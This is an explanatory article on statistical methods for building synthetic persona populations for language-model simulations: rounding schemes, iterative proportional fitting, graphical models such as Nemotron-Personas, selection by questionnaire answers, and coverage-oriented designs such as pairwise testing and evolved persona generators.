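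A more serious error appears in plans with many dimensions. Suppose a planner wants 30 personas and there are ten independent unusual traits, each found in 20% of people. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. About 32% of people have three or more of the traits, but each particular set of three has a proportional share of only 0.05 of a persona. The largest remainders all belong to combinations with two or fewer traits, so the plan has four personas with none of the traits, ten with one and sixteen with two. No persona has three or more, and each trait appears in an average of 14% of personas instead of 20%. The method is repeatable and easy to explain, but it systematically removes people who are unusual in several ways at once.

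#### Random rounding

Random rounding uses the fractional part of an expected number as the probability of rounding up. An expected number of 1.92 has a 92% chance of becoming 2 and otherwise becomes 1, while 0.32 has a 32% chance of becoming 1 and otherwise becomes 0. Over many plans, each combination gets its expected number on average, so the method isn't biased against people with rare combinations.

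Any single plan can still miss its targets. If the program rounds each combination separately, the region's total has a standard deviation of 1.4 people and equals 20 only 28% of the time. The program rounds down both groups of rural people over 65 in 35% of plans (0.68 × 0.52).

#### Truncate, replicate, sample

Lovelace and Ballas (2013), in *‘Truncate, replicate, sample’*, combined fixed and random rounding in a way that always gives the right total. Their method has three steps:

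1. Truncate: drop the fractions and set them aside.
2. Replicate: put as many copies of each entry on the list as its whole number says.
3. Sample: fill the remaining places at random, using the fractions as the relative chances and choosing each entry at most once.

In the region, truncation and replication give 13 people, and the last step picks seven of the 12 combinations to get one more person each. A combination with an expected number of 3.20 therefore gets 3 or 4 people, whereas plain random draws could give it a number such as 0 or 7.

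A recent persona system uses the method on survey records instead of combinations. Lämmer, Colley and Ebel (2026), in *GTA*, simulated traffic in Berlin with Generative Traffic Agents, which are personas that plan their day and choose how to travel. Each record in their German mobility survey has a weight that says how much of the population it represents. For a population of N, the program rescales the weights so that they add up to N:

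new weight = N × old weight / sum of all old weights

A record with a new weight of 2.3 produces two agents and has roughly a 30% chance of producing a third. A language model then writes a description for each agent.

Lovelace and Ballas tested the method on 71 areas of Sheffield. They fitted weights for 4,933 survey records to census figures on age and sex, occupation, mode of travel to work and commuting distance. Then they converted the weights to whole numbers of people in five ways and added up each result's differences from the census. The table shows four of the methods. The threshold method is close to largest-remainder rounding, and proportional draws pick people at random according to their full weights.

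| Method | Error compared with fractional weights | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding | 13 times | 13% too few |
| Threshold | 7 times | 0.3% too many |
| Proportional draws | 3.8 times | exact |
| Truncate, replicate, sample | 3.2 times | exact |

The threshold method lowers a cut-off in small steps, adding a person for each combination whose fraction is above it, until there are enough people. Ties can make it overshoot. In the region, it would add a person for each of the two combinations with a fraction of 0.48 and end up with 21 people.

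The comparison slightly favours the two random methods, because Lovelace and Ballas ran each 20 times and kept the best result. Proportional draws also did better on commuting distance than the truncate, replicate, sample method. A planner can likewise generate many plans and keep the one whose attribute totals are closest to the targets.

The method doesn't control the attribute totals, so the region's plan could have anywhere from two to seven rural people, though the extremes are unlikely. It also has little advantage when almost all the expected numbers are below 1, as in a plan for 30 people with ten dimensions, because truncation then assigns almost no personas and the method becomes much like a plain random draw.

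The third error arises because the function that Lovelace and Ballas used picks one entry at a time, which gives combinations with small fractions a slightly too high chance of being picked. Suppose three combinations have fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and there are two places to fill. The last combination should get a place 20% of the time. It has a 10% chance of being picked first, and if it isn't, its chance of being picked second is 0.2 / 1.1, or 18%. Its overall chance is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.18 = 26%.

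Systematic sampling, an older technique from survey statistics, corrects this. The program lays the fractions end to end along a line, which is seven units long for the region. It picks a random starting point within the first unit, then takes the combination at that point and at every whole unit after it. Each combination now gets an extra person with a probability exactly equal to its fraction. The order along the line also matters. The fractions of the six rural combinations add up to three, so if these combinations are next to each other, they always receive three of the seven extra people. With the one rural person left after truncation, that makes the correct total of four. The fractions of the two groups of rural people over 65 add up to 0.8, so if these groups are also next to each other, 80% of plans have one such person and 20% have none.

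This ordering can't protect every attribute at once, and the totals for age and education may still be off by a person or more. The *humanleague* software (Smith, 2018) starts from the attribute totals instead. It generates whole-number populations from them using quasirandom numbers, which are spread more evenly than ordinary random ones. It can also convert an existing table of fractions to whole numbers.

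## Getting the joint distribution right

The plan for 20 personas multiplied the shares of separate attributes. With 20% of adults aged 65 or over and 40% holding degrees, this gave a share of 8% for older graduates, or 1.6 personas. Careful rounding turns 1.6 into one or two personas, but it can't correct the figure if 1.6 was wrong to begin with. Where universities have expanded, older people are less likely than younger people to have degrees, so the true figure would be lower.

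### What the marginals leave open

If a share p of the population has one attribute and a share q has another, the share with both must lie between two limits:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(p, q)

The upper limit holds because there can't be more older graduates than older people, or than graduates. The lower limit is above zero only when the two shares add up to more than 100%, because then the groups have to overlap. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. They are 0% and 20% for older graduates, and 40% and 60% for urban people without degrees. The lower limit for the second group is 40% because 80% and 60% add up to 140%, which is 40 points over 100%.

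All three populations below have 20% older people and 40% graduates.

| Share of adults | No older graduates | Independence | All older people are graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, degree | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 65 or over, no degree | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| Under 65, degree | 40% | 32% | 20% |
| Under 65, no degree | 40% | 48% | 60% |

Suppose a survey asks about closing bank branches, and 80% of older people without degrees object, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, 32% of the first population would object, 27% of the second and 20% of the third. All three populations would pass a check of their attribute totals.

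The joint distribution doesn't always affect the overall result. If being older and lacking a degree each raised opposition by a fixed number of percentage points, with no extra effect from having both, all three populations would give the same average. The error appears when a combination has an extra effect, or when the researcher reports results for a subgroup such as older people.

Tables for pairs of attributes aren't always enough either. Suppose half of a population has a degree, half lives in a city, half owns a car, and each pair of attributes is independent. Each of the eight possible combinations could make up 12.5% of the population. But the same tables also fit a population in which 25% have all three attributes, 25% have only a degree, 25% only live in a city and 25% only own a car.

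A synthetic population can have nearly twice as many older graduates as it should, even when every person in it is believable. This is harder to notice than an obvious error like the three-year-old surgeon in NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* who has been married for 30 years.

### Iterative proportional fitting

Iterative proportional fitting combines accurate totals, usually from a census, with a smaller survey that asked the same people about several attributes. The survey supplies a starting table called the seed. Suppose 100 adults answered a survey with these results:

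| | Degree | No degree | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Under 65 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| All | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The survey has too many older people and too few graduates for the region, where the totals per 100 adults are 20 and 40. The procedure corrects one set of totals at a time:

1. Multiply each row by its target divided by its current total. The older row becomes 5 × 20/25 = 4 and 20 × 20/25 = 16. The younger row becomes 32 and 48.
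2. Do the same for the columns. They now add up to 36 and 64 instead of 40 and 60, so multiply the first by 40/36 and the second by 60/64.
3. The second step has pushed the rows slightly off target again, to 19.44 and 80.56. Repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing.

| Combination | Seed | After rows | After columns | After second round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, degree | 5 | 4.00 | 4.44 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
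| 65 or over, no degree | 20 | 16.00 | 15.00 | 15.40 | 15.41 |
| Under 65, degree | 30 | 32.00 | 35.56 | 35.42 | 35.41 |
| Under 65, no degree | 45 | 48.00 | 45.00 | 44.60 | 44.59 |

Older graduates make up 4.6% of the fitted population, so a set of 20 should have 0.9 of them instead of 1.6.

The procedure changes the totals but keeps the strength of the link between age and education, as measured by the odds ratio. In the seed, the odds that an older person has a degree are 5 to 20, or 0.25. For a younger person they are 30 to 45, or 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives

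(5 × 45) / (20 × 30) = 0.375

Multiplying a row or column by any number changes the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the ratio in the final table is still (4.59 × 44.59) / (15.41 × 35.41) = 0.375. But the share of older people with degrees rises from 20% in the seed to 23% in the fitted table, and the share of younger people with degrees rises from 40% to 44%.

The result therefore depends heavily on the seed. A seed with the same number in every cell has an odds ratio of 1, and fitting it reproduces the independent plan's 8%. Using a national survey as the seed gives the region the national odds ratio, even if the region is unusual because many retired academics have moved there. A small survey gives a noisy ratio. If three more of the 25 older respondents had been graduates, the fitted share of older graduates would have been 6.7%.

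With more attributes, the procedure cycles through the totals for each one. It can also fit published tables for pairs of attributes, such as age by sex, so the result depends less on the seed. Pollsters use the same arithmetic to adjust the weights of individual respondents and call it raking.

### Impossible combinations and missed ones

A zero in the seed stays zero, because multiplying it by any number leaves it unchanged. If all 25 older respondents had lacked degrees, the fitted table would have no older graduates, 20 older non-graduates, 40 younger graduates and 40 younger non-graduates. Every total would be correct even though the table omits the region's older graduates.

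Some zeros in the table are correct because the combination is impossible. Statisticians call these structural zeros, and an example is a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A sampling zero is a combination that exists but the survey happened to miss. If rural graduates over 65 make up 1.6% of adults, as the independent plan assumed, a random survey of 100 people has a 20% chance of including none of them (0.984¹⁰⁰). The two kinds of zero look the same in the table, so the planner needs outside knowledge or a larger dataset to tell them apart.

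One repair is to put a small number in every empty cell that is possible and leave the impossible ones at zero. The region's plan with income and household type has 240 combinations, so a survey of 100 people leaves at least 140 of them empty. If all of those were possible, adding half a person to each would put at least 70 invented people alongside the 100 real ones, which could weaken the links the survey was supposed to provide. A much smaller number does less damage but makes the people the survey missed very rare in the plan.

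### Drawing whole records from microdata

Microdata are records of individual people from a survey or census. Copying a whole record avoids having to estimate how attributes go together, because all the attributes in a record come from one real person.

Vivarium, a simulation platform, uses this method to create an artificial American population for testing software that matches records of the same person across databases. It first draws entire households from the American Community Survey's public records for 2016 to 2020, using the survey's weights, and creates a simulated person for each member. It then adds people who live in shared accommodation, such as prisons, nursing homes and college dormitories, until they make up about 3% of the population. Drawing entire households preserves links that would be lost by drawing people one by one, such as those between spouses of similar ages and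 between children and the parents they live with.

The program can choose the same record several times. With a small survey, this is likely even after a few draws. If the program draws 20 times at random from 100 equally weighted records, there is an 87% chance that it will choose at least one record more than once. Vivarium makes the copies less alike by slightly altering ages and locations. For personas, the language model can write a different story for each copy, but their recorded attributes remain the same.

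Microdata can't supply people the survey missed or facts it didn't record. The American records give no exact age above 99, so Vivarium's population starts with no centenarians. They also show whether somebody lives in an institution but not which type, so the program assigns each resident to a prison, a nursing home or another institution with equal probability. This reintroduces the independence error, since a 90-year-old resident is as likely to be placed in a prison as in a nursing home.

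The same thing can happen when a planner adds political views or personality to census records. A national survey may also have only a handful of respondents from one town. Planners can rake the survey's weights to local totals, as Lovelace and Ballas did for Sheffield, but this assumes that the survey contains people like the town's residents.

### Graphical models and Nemotron-Personas

A probabilistic graphical model estimates the joint distribution from several smaller tables. Each attribute is a point in a network, and arrows lead to it from the attributes on which it depends. MetaPersona's arrows count research findings, whereas arrows in this kind of network stand for conditional probabilities. A simple model might use

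P(age, sex, place, education, occupation) = P(age, sex, place) × P(education | age, sex, place) × P(occupation | education, age, sex)

A program draws age, sex and place together, then education given those three, and then occupation given education, age and sex. Each step can use a different table, so no single survey has to cover all five attributes. Leaving an attribute out of a step assumes that it makes no difference once the included attributes are known. The occupation step leaves out place, so two people with the same education, age and sex have the same chance of any occupation wherever they live.

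NVIDIA uses such models for Nemotron-Personas, a collection of about 53 million personas from seven countries. Each persona is one description of a simulated person, and the same person can have several. *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) lists nine million personas but only one million records, because each record contains nine descriptions of one person, covering topics such as work, money and travel. All the simulated people are adults.

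The American model makes the formula's assumption that occupation is independent of location given education, age and sex. This simplification is understandable, since a table of 560 occupations by 29,000 postal areas would have over 16 million cells even without other attributes. Location can still affect occupation indirectly, because places differ in education, age and sex.

But the assumption can put people in the wrong places. Suppose 80% of the region's men without degrees live in urban areas. Farmers make up 0.25% of these urban men and 4% of their rural counterparts, or 1% overall. Without the link between farming and location, the model applies the 1% rate to both areas, so 80% of its farmers live in urban areas, compared with 20% in the real region.

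NVIDIA makes different assumptions for other countries.

| Set | Attributes tied to data | Stated simplification |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Name, sex, age, ethnic background, marital status, education, occupation, location | Occupation is independent of location, given education, age and sex |
| Japan | Demographic attributes based on the Japanese census | Occupation is independent of education, given prefecture and sex |
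| South Korea | Demographic attributes, plus income, housing and several health measures | Sex, income, education and field of study affect occupation separately |

NVIDIA's Japanese assumption is the most surprising because, taken literally, it means that male doctors in Osaka have the same mix of education as male labourers there. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, which describes the Korean set, gives the combined effect of sex and field of study as an example of what the model leaves out. If women with engineering degrees are less likely to become engineers than the separate figures for women and for engineering graduates suggest, the Korean set won't show it.

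According to NVIDIA's *Data Designer Tutorial*, the pipeline's code draws a score for each Big Five trait from a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of about 10. It draws each trait independently of the other four and of age, sex and occupation, so salespeople are, on average, no more outgoing than night guards. Some attributes have no data behind them. NVIDIA's list of fields includes religion for India, Brazil and Singapore but not for the United States, and the American set also has no income field. A language model has to fill such gaps when it writes the personas.

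Two studies have checked the Korean set. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared the joint distribution of sex, age group and province in the set's one million records with official statistics. The closest match was the 2024 census of Korean nationals, at a distance of 0.56 percentage points, which moving about 5,600 records to other combinations would remove. The official figures changed by more than twice that distance between January 2025 and April 2026, so the choice of reference date matters more than the remaining error.

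Bae also found the set's core demographics of sex, age and province intact. These are easier to get right because official tables often cover them jointly. Bae says a faithful Korean population should also show how occupations divide between men and women and how military conscription affects men's lives. NVIDIA's simplified treatment of occupation could cause errors in the first of these patterns.

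### SemaPop

*SemaPop* (Qin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) generates demographic attributes from persona text, whereas most persona systems do the reverse. A language model writes a persona for each survey record and converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A generative adversarial network then learns to generate a full record from those numbers and random noise. One of its neural networks produces records while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. An added penalty keeps the attribute totals close to their targets.

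Qin and colleagues trained the program on 50,873 records and compared its output with a reference population of about two million. In the table, precision is the share of generated people whose exact combination of attributes occurs in the reference population. Recall is the share of the reference population whose combination the program generated.

| Method | Error on single attributes | Error on pairs | Precision | Recall |
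|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network (a graphical model) | 0.0119 | 0.0679 | 4.6% | 79.6% |
| Diffusion model | 0.0118 | 0.0679 | 18.7% | 91.5% |
| Adversarial network without personas | 0.0111 | 0.0607 | 52.0% | 93.1% |
| SemaPop | 0.0104 | 0.0554 | 74.0% | 93.4% |

The methods hardly differ on single attributes, but their precision ranges from under 5% to 74%. A believable person can easily have no exact match in the reference population, because age alone has 106 values and the reference population is itself a sample of a larger one. The low figures therefore don't mean that 95% of the Bayesian network's people are impossible. The larger population is also a synthetic imitation of Sweden, so the test shows how well each method reproduces another simulation.

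Changing the personas can change how a simulated population travels, which would be useful for planning a bus network. When Qin and colleagues shifted the numbers behind the personas towards public transport, infrequent users' average rose from 0.36 trips to 2.23. Editing the text was less reliable. Removing references to public transport from frequent users' personas cut their trips by about 1.5 on average, but adding such references to infrequent users' personas had almost no effect.

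The study also raked the generated people to match target totals, which can leave a few people with most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = 1 / (sum of the squared weights), where the weights add up to 1

The region's set has 12 personas, one per combination, but weighting them to the independent plan reduces the effective size to 7.4. SemaPop kept a larger effective size when it was trained with the penalty on attribute totals. To use the method, a planner needs tens of thousands of individual records or must accept a different test of its quality from the one Qin and colleagues ran.

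### Selecting personas by their answers

A persona population can match real demographics and still give unrealistic answers if its mix of personalities is wrong. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, had a language model answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as personas from six existing collections, including Nemotron-Personas. No collection's answers matched those of about a million real people. Reserved and emotionally unstable personas were especially scarce.

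Their alternative starts from what people have written about themselves. They collected about 136 million posts from Reddit, Twitter and blogs. A language model cleaned the text and removed posts that were harmful or had little personal content. For each author with at least six remaining posts, the model wrote a persona of up to 100 words and had to base every claim on the posts. Another model call scored the personas for accuracy and completeness, and 160,409 passed. Four people checked 210 of the personas against the original posts and judged 208 to be faithful.

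This pool reflects people who post a lot online, so it needs correcting. Hu and colleagues had a model answer the Big Five questionnaire as each persona and then chose personas in two stages. The first, importance-based selection, gives each persona a weight:

weight = how common its answers are among real people / how common they are among the personas

If reserved people make up 30% of the real respondents but 10% of the personas, each reserved persona has a weight of 3. The other personas make up 90% but should make up 70%, so each has a weight of 0.78. The researchers ranked the personas by weight and kept the top 70%. This removes many of the over-represented personas but doesn't give the rest the right proportions.

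The second stage uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. Each persona gets an equal share of the total to distribute among the real respondents, and each respondent can receive only a fixed amount. The cost of a match is the squared difference between the two sets of answers, with a weight for each question. Where there are too many similar personas, the nearby respondents fill up and some of the personas' shares must go to people who answered differently. Their average cost then rises, and they become less likely to enter the final set:

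chance of selection ∝ exp(−average cost / τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly cost matters. Hu and colleagues drew 5,000 personas in this way.

They tested the result on seven tasks. Four were questionnaires: the Big Five and three shorter or more specialised ones on concern for the future, traits associated with firstborn children, and grit. The other three were the World Values Survey, a survey of 20,103 American high-school students about health risks, and SocSci, a collection of 210 social science experiments. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers. Lower is better, and figures can be compared only within a row.

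| Task | Best existing or model-written set | New personas before selection | New personas after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 0.247 | 0.222 | 0.162 |
| Concern for the future | 0.210 | 0.198 | 0.195 |
| Firstborn traits | 0.242 | 0.238 | 0.222 |
| Grit | 0.297 | 0.252 | 0.245 |
| World Values Survey, average of three regions | 0.834 | 0.820 | 0.782 |
| American high-school students | 0.457 | 0.442 | 0.290 |
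| Social science experiments | 0.225 | 0.212 | 0.210 |

The selected personas did best on every task. Selection cut the distance by 27% on the Big Five questionnaire, which it was designed to match, but by only 1% to 7% on the other three. Across those three questionnaires and four measures of distance, the average distance was 0.337 for the best existing set, 0.239 for the new personas before selection, and 0.226 after it. Nearly 90% of the improvement was there before selection, so most of it seems to be due to the personas themselves, which came from real people's writing.

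The large gain for high-school students has another explanation, because for that survey and the World Values Survey, the researchers retrieved personas similar to the target group and had a model rewrite them to fit it. For instance, a Canadian woman with an early job became a 16-year-old in California. Comparing teenage personas with a general adult population is a weak test of whether the selection worked.

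The gains were small but consistent. Over five runs, selection raised the accuracy of individual answers from 71.6% to 72.3%. Nemotron-Personas scored 69.5%, and applying the same selection to it raised its accuracy to 71.2%, so the method can also improve someone else's collection.

Hu and colleagues also compared their method with iterative proportional fitting, which an earlier simulation system, SocioVerse, used. SocioVerse's American election study fits a pool of social media users to totals for gender, race, age group, ideology and party. On the Big Five questionnaire, a random selection from the new personas scored 0.222, proportional fitting 0.206, importance-based selection 0.183 and both stages together 0.162. The comparison favours the new method because that method selects directly for Big Five answers. Proportional fitting might have done better on a test of whether the set had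 the right number of older graduates.

Correlations between traits test the joint distribution more directly. Averaged over the four personality questionnaires, the simulated correlations differed from the human ones by 0.37 for the selected personas, 0.38 before selection, 0.87 for Nemotron-Personas and 1.07 for personas written by GPT-4o. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so even 0.37 is a large error. Nemotron's independent trait scores can't fully explain its error, because independent traits have correlations near zero, which would produce an error of 0.87 only if human traits were almost perfectly correlated. The language model probably adds false correlations when it writes the personas or answers as them.

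This approach needs a large collection of personal writing, a large set of human answers to the same questionnaire, and about eight million model answers to score the whole pool. The selection also depends on the model that gives those answers. With Phi-4, a smaller model, the selection reduced the Big Five distance only from 0.119 to 0.113.

The method can't recover people who rarely post, or facts that people never mention online. The reference answers came from volunteers who took an online test in English, so a perfect match would reproduce that group's personalities, not the world's. The selection also has no targets for age, education or place. A planner could rake the selected personas to the region's totals, but would first need each author's age and education, which many posts don't reveal.

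## Planning for coverage of rare and possible people

A plan that matches the joint distribution often leaves rare people out of a small set. A developer who wants to know where a product fails needs more rare people, and sometimes needs people who appear in no dataset.

### Why a proportional plan misses rare users

For one test, Paglieri and colleagues invented an app called PlateMate that charges $140 a week for seven days of delivered meals. Their personas raised problems a typical customer wouldn't have. Personas in shared flats had no room in the fridge for a week's food, and some older personas needed to order by landline. A single persona is enough to reveal a problem like these, whatever share of real customers it represents.

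A group with share p has a 95% chance of appearing in a random set of N personas if

N ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

For a group that makes up 1% of users, N is 299. If 5% of people can't use a website, regardless of age or place, then rural people over 65 who can't use one make up 0.2% of the invented region's adults, and N is 1,497. Fixed quotas don't help, because they round such a small group to zero in any modestly sized set. The alternative is to stop matching the real shares and spread the personas over the range of possible people.

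### Space-filling designs

Engineers have a similar problem when each run of a simulation takes so much computation that they can test only a few settings. *Sampling Plans*, a chapter on computer experiments in Sequential Parameter Optimization, calls a plan space-filling if it spreads its points evenly over all possible settings. A grid does this, but its size multiplies with every added attribute, and it repeats values, so a grid of 25 personas on two scales has only five different values on each.

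Latin hypercube sampling avoids the repetition. The planner divides each scale into as many equal bands as there are personas, then places the personas so that every band of every scale contains exactly one. A program does this by shuffling the band numbers separately for each attribute, then reading across the lists to get each persona's bands. The shuffled quota labels for the region worked much the same way, except that their bands followed the real shares. The positions below come from the chapter's five-point example, which uses two invented scales from 0 to 1.

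| Persona | Trust in technology | Patience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Five personas cover five levels of each attribute, while a full grid would need 25. But if the shuffled lists happen to come out in the same order, patience rises exactly with trust, and the set has no trusting but impatient users. A maximin plan guards against this by making the smallest distance between any two personas as large as possible. That distance is 0.45 in the table and 0.28 in the plan where both attributes rise together.

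A related score takes all the distances into account:

φ = (sum over all pairs of 1 / distanceᵖ)^(1/p)

A sampling plan's score rises when pairs of points are close together, so lower is better. In Computational Design Lab's *Sampling Plans*, a 15-point Latin hypercube scores 0.79. A simple spacing rule lowers the score to 0.71, and a longer search lowers it to 0.35, so letting a program compare many plans is worthwhile.

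Quasi-random sequences also fill gaps, but one point at a time. The simplest sequence on a single scale runs 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8, and each new point lands in one of the largest gaps. Sobol sequences extend the idea to several attributes. A planner can add personas to such a plan later, whereas adding five people to a Latin hypercube for 20 doesn't produce one for 25.

Spacing rules also work for categories. PersonaGym can reject a new persona that differs from an existing one on fewer than three attributes, and tries up to 100 times to find one that passes. This prevents near-copies but doesn't guarantee that any particular combination of attributes appears.

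### Covering every pair of values

Software testers have a more systematic method for attributes with a few fixed values. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* defines pairwise testing as testing in which every possible pair of values appears in at least one test. If a developer describes users by four attributes with three values each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but nine personas can cover all the pairs.

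| Persona | Age | Work | Confidence online | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 35 | Student | High | Alone |
| 2 | Under 35 | Employed | Medium | Partner |
| 3 | Under 35 | Retired | Low | Children |
| 4 | 35 to 64 | Student | Medium | Children |
| 5 | 35 to 64 | Employed | Low | Alone |
| 6 | 35 to 64 | Retired | High | Partner |
| 7 | 65 or over | Student | Low | Partner |
| 8 | 65 or over | Employed | High | Children |
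| 9 | 65 or over | Retired | Medium | Alone |

Any two columns of the table contain all nine pairs of their values. The reduction grows quickly with more attributes. Twenty attributes with five values each have about 95 trillion combinations, but as few as 45 tests cover every pair of values, according to the book chapter *Combinatorial Testing*. NIST, the US standards agency, says the smallest possible number is generally unknown, so programs search for a plan that is short enough.

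Persona 3 shows the main drawback. Hardly anybody under 35 is retired, but the method requires such a persona because it treats every pair as equally important. The developer can't just delete persona 3, because it is also the only retired person with low confidence. One solution is to make persona 3 a student and add a tenth person who is over 65, retired, has low confidence and lives with children. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* describes free NIST software that automatically leaves out forbidden combinations, but somebody has to list them first. Space-filling designs have the same weakness. If the two scales are age and years of work experience, they will include a 20-year-old with 40 years of experience.

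The plan also misses most combinations of three values, since the nine personas cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples. It has a person over 65 with low confidence, a person over 65 who lives alone, and a person with low confidence who lives alone. Nobody is all three, though such a person could easily get stuck on a login page with no one to ask. Covering all triples takes more people. For five attributes with two values each, the tables in Ministry of Testing's *Software testers unite* cover every pair with six tests and every triple with 11. Covering every combination would take 32.

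Pairwise testing suits software because most faults depend on only a few settings. It may work less well for people, since whether someone gives up on an app can depend on the combination of their age, health, money and mood.

### Persona Generators

Both kinds of design produce sets of values for a list of attributes, and a language model still has to turn each set into a person who behaves accordingly. Paglieri and colleagues optimised the whole process for coverage by improving a program that can generate a population of personas for any context, rather than improving a single population.

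Their test material consists of questionnaires with a context, usually two or three diversity axes, and questions answered on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 of these, using four established questionnaires as models. The contexts range from plant-based diets in India in 2025 to morale in the Trojan War. Thirty were for training, ten for validation and ten for the final test. The aim is to find the code φ* that gives the most diverse answers on average:

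φ* = argmax over φ of the average of M(Ψ(G(c, D, N), I))

The generator G runs the code φ on a context c, a set of axes D and a number of personas N. Ψ applies the question set I to each persona and averages the answers along each axis to give the persona a position. M measures how spread out the positions are.

The generator works in two stages. In stage 1, the model goes through the population in order and assigns each person a rough position on every axis, so each assignment can take the earlier ones into account. In stage 2, it expands the descriptions into full personas in parallel, which saves time. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model, wrote the personas and also answered the questions as them. For every question, it identified the kind of situation, the kind of person the persona was, and what such a person would do. The program cleared the persona's memory after each question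 so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

#### How the code improves

The search began with three versions of the generator. One invented formative memories for each persona, another wrote the personas in smaller batches, and the third picked positions on the axes with quasi-random numbers and had the model put them into words. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for improving programs, then repeatedly had Gemini 2.5 Pro edit the code, generated 25 personas per context with each new version, scored their answers, and kept promising versions for further editing. The editing instructions ranged from asking for people at the extremes of each axis to "Suggest a crazy idea". The search took about three days, 1,000 calls to Gemini and 25 million calls to Gemma, but running the finished generator takes little compute.

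The score combined six measures because a program can easily do well on just one in an unhelpful way. For example, a few extreme personas produce a large outer boundary even if nobody is in the middle.

| Measure | Meaning | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the space within a set distance of a persona | Higher |
| Hull volume | Volume inside the outer boundary of the set | Higher |
| Average distance | Mean distance between two personas | Higher |
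| Minimum distance | Distance between the two closest personas | Higher |
| Dispersion | Radius of the largest gap | Lower |
| KL divergence | Difference from an even, quasi-random spread | Lower |

To measure coverage, a program places 10,000 random points in the space and counts those within a set distance of a persona. Paglieri and colleagues chose the distance so that a quasi-random set of the same size would cover at least 99% of the points.

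Most of the best programs ended up with the same changes. They used quasi-random numbers to pick positions and generated personas in the first person. They also replaced childhood memories with beliefs and rules of thumb, and included examples of how the person behaves. A typical persona is Elias, a former union electrician who lost his job to automation and reacts to any new AI system by asking who profits from it.

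#### What the tests found

The comparison included four simpler methods. Diversity Prompting prompts a model for diverse personas. The standard generator in Concordia, the DeepMind simulation library that runs the questionnaires, bases personas on formative memories. The other two were Nemotron-Personas and a prompt with only a name, such as "John". On the ten test questionnaires, 25 personas from the best evolved generator covered 82% of the space, against 73% for the best of the other methods and 44% for names alone. The table gives results for 100 personas, where coverage is lower because the set distance shrinks as the number of personas grows.

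| Method | Coverage | Hull volume | Largest gap | KL divergence | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Generator | 59% | 0.68 | 2.15 | 26.8 | 3.07 |
| Diversity Prompting | 52% | 0.36 | 2.57 | 20.7 | 2.35 |
| Concordia | 42% | 0.16 | 2.96 | 27.9 | 1.54 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 31% | 0.08 | 3.05 | 35.6 | 0.90 |
| Name only | 23% | 0.04 | 3.32 | 41.2 | 0.74 |

The evolved generator reaches much further towards the extremes, but Diversity Prompting spreads its 100 personas more evenly, as measured by KL divergence. The evolved code also works with other models. With 25 personas, its coverage was 81% with Qwen 3.5 27B and 75% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Paglieri and colleagues ran the main search only once because of its cost, so it isn't clear how much the results of a second search would differ. The comparison also puts Nemotron-Personas at a disadvantage, because it is a ready-made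 collection of modern people who had to answer questionnaires about Viking warriors and Camelot.

A more basic problem with these scores is that a persona's profile can state the trait being measured. Elias's profile says that his "AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and appraisal of the threat from artificial general intelligence (AGI) is one of the two axes that the questionnaire measures. The same model then reads this number and answers as Elias. High coverage therefore partly shows that Gemma can turn a stated score into matching answers. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 81 articles, warns about this kind of circularity, in which one model both generates and evaluates the output.

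Two other tests depend less on the axes of invented questionnaires. In one, 100 personas per method answered the Big Five questionnaire, and the researchers compared them with 1,000 real people. In the other, sets of 25 personas reacted to PlateMate and to MoveMate, an invented assistant that plans a move to London. A language model extracted the problems they raised, and the researchers pooled the problems from all five methods. The last two columns give the share of this pool that each method's personas raised.

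| Method | Range of human answers covered | KL divergence from human answers | PlateMate | MoveMate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Generator | 62.9% | 0.99 | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Diversity Prompting | 54.1% | 2.16 | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-Personas | 51.5% | 3.00 | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Concordia | 44.0% | 3.73 | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| Name only | 28.1% | 5.03 | 15.7% | 46.9% |

The evolved generator came first throughout, but its lead over Diversity Prompting on PlateMate is within the margin of error. For a developer who wants 25 test users, simply asking for diverse people gets most of the benefit. The pool contains only problems that some persona raised, so a problem that every method missed doesn't count against any of them.

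### How far the case for coverage holds

Coverage has a clear advantage when nobody knows the true proportions. One of the test contexts is mass unemployment caused by AI in 2035, and no survey can show how people would react to that. A spread of possible reactions can still help someone prepare, as long as they don't read the share of angry personas as a forecast.

Paglieri and colleagues go further and argue that coverage isn't at odds with realistic proportions, because on the Big Five test the set built for coverage also came closest to the human distribution. This is a good argument against the other methods, whose personas cluster around agreeable, stereotypical answers, since spreading out a set that is much too narrow will usually make it more realistic. But real people cluster too, so a set that fills the space evenly would have too many extreme people. The evolved generator hasn't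 reached that point. Groups of real people that the researchers had set aside covered 91% of the human range, and the generator covered about two thirds as much.

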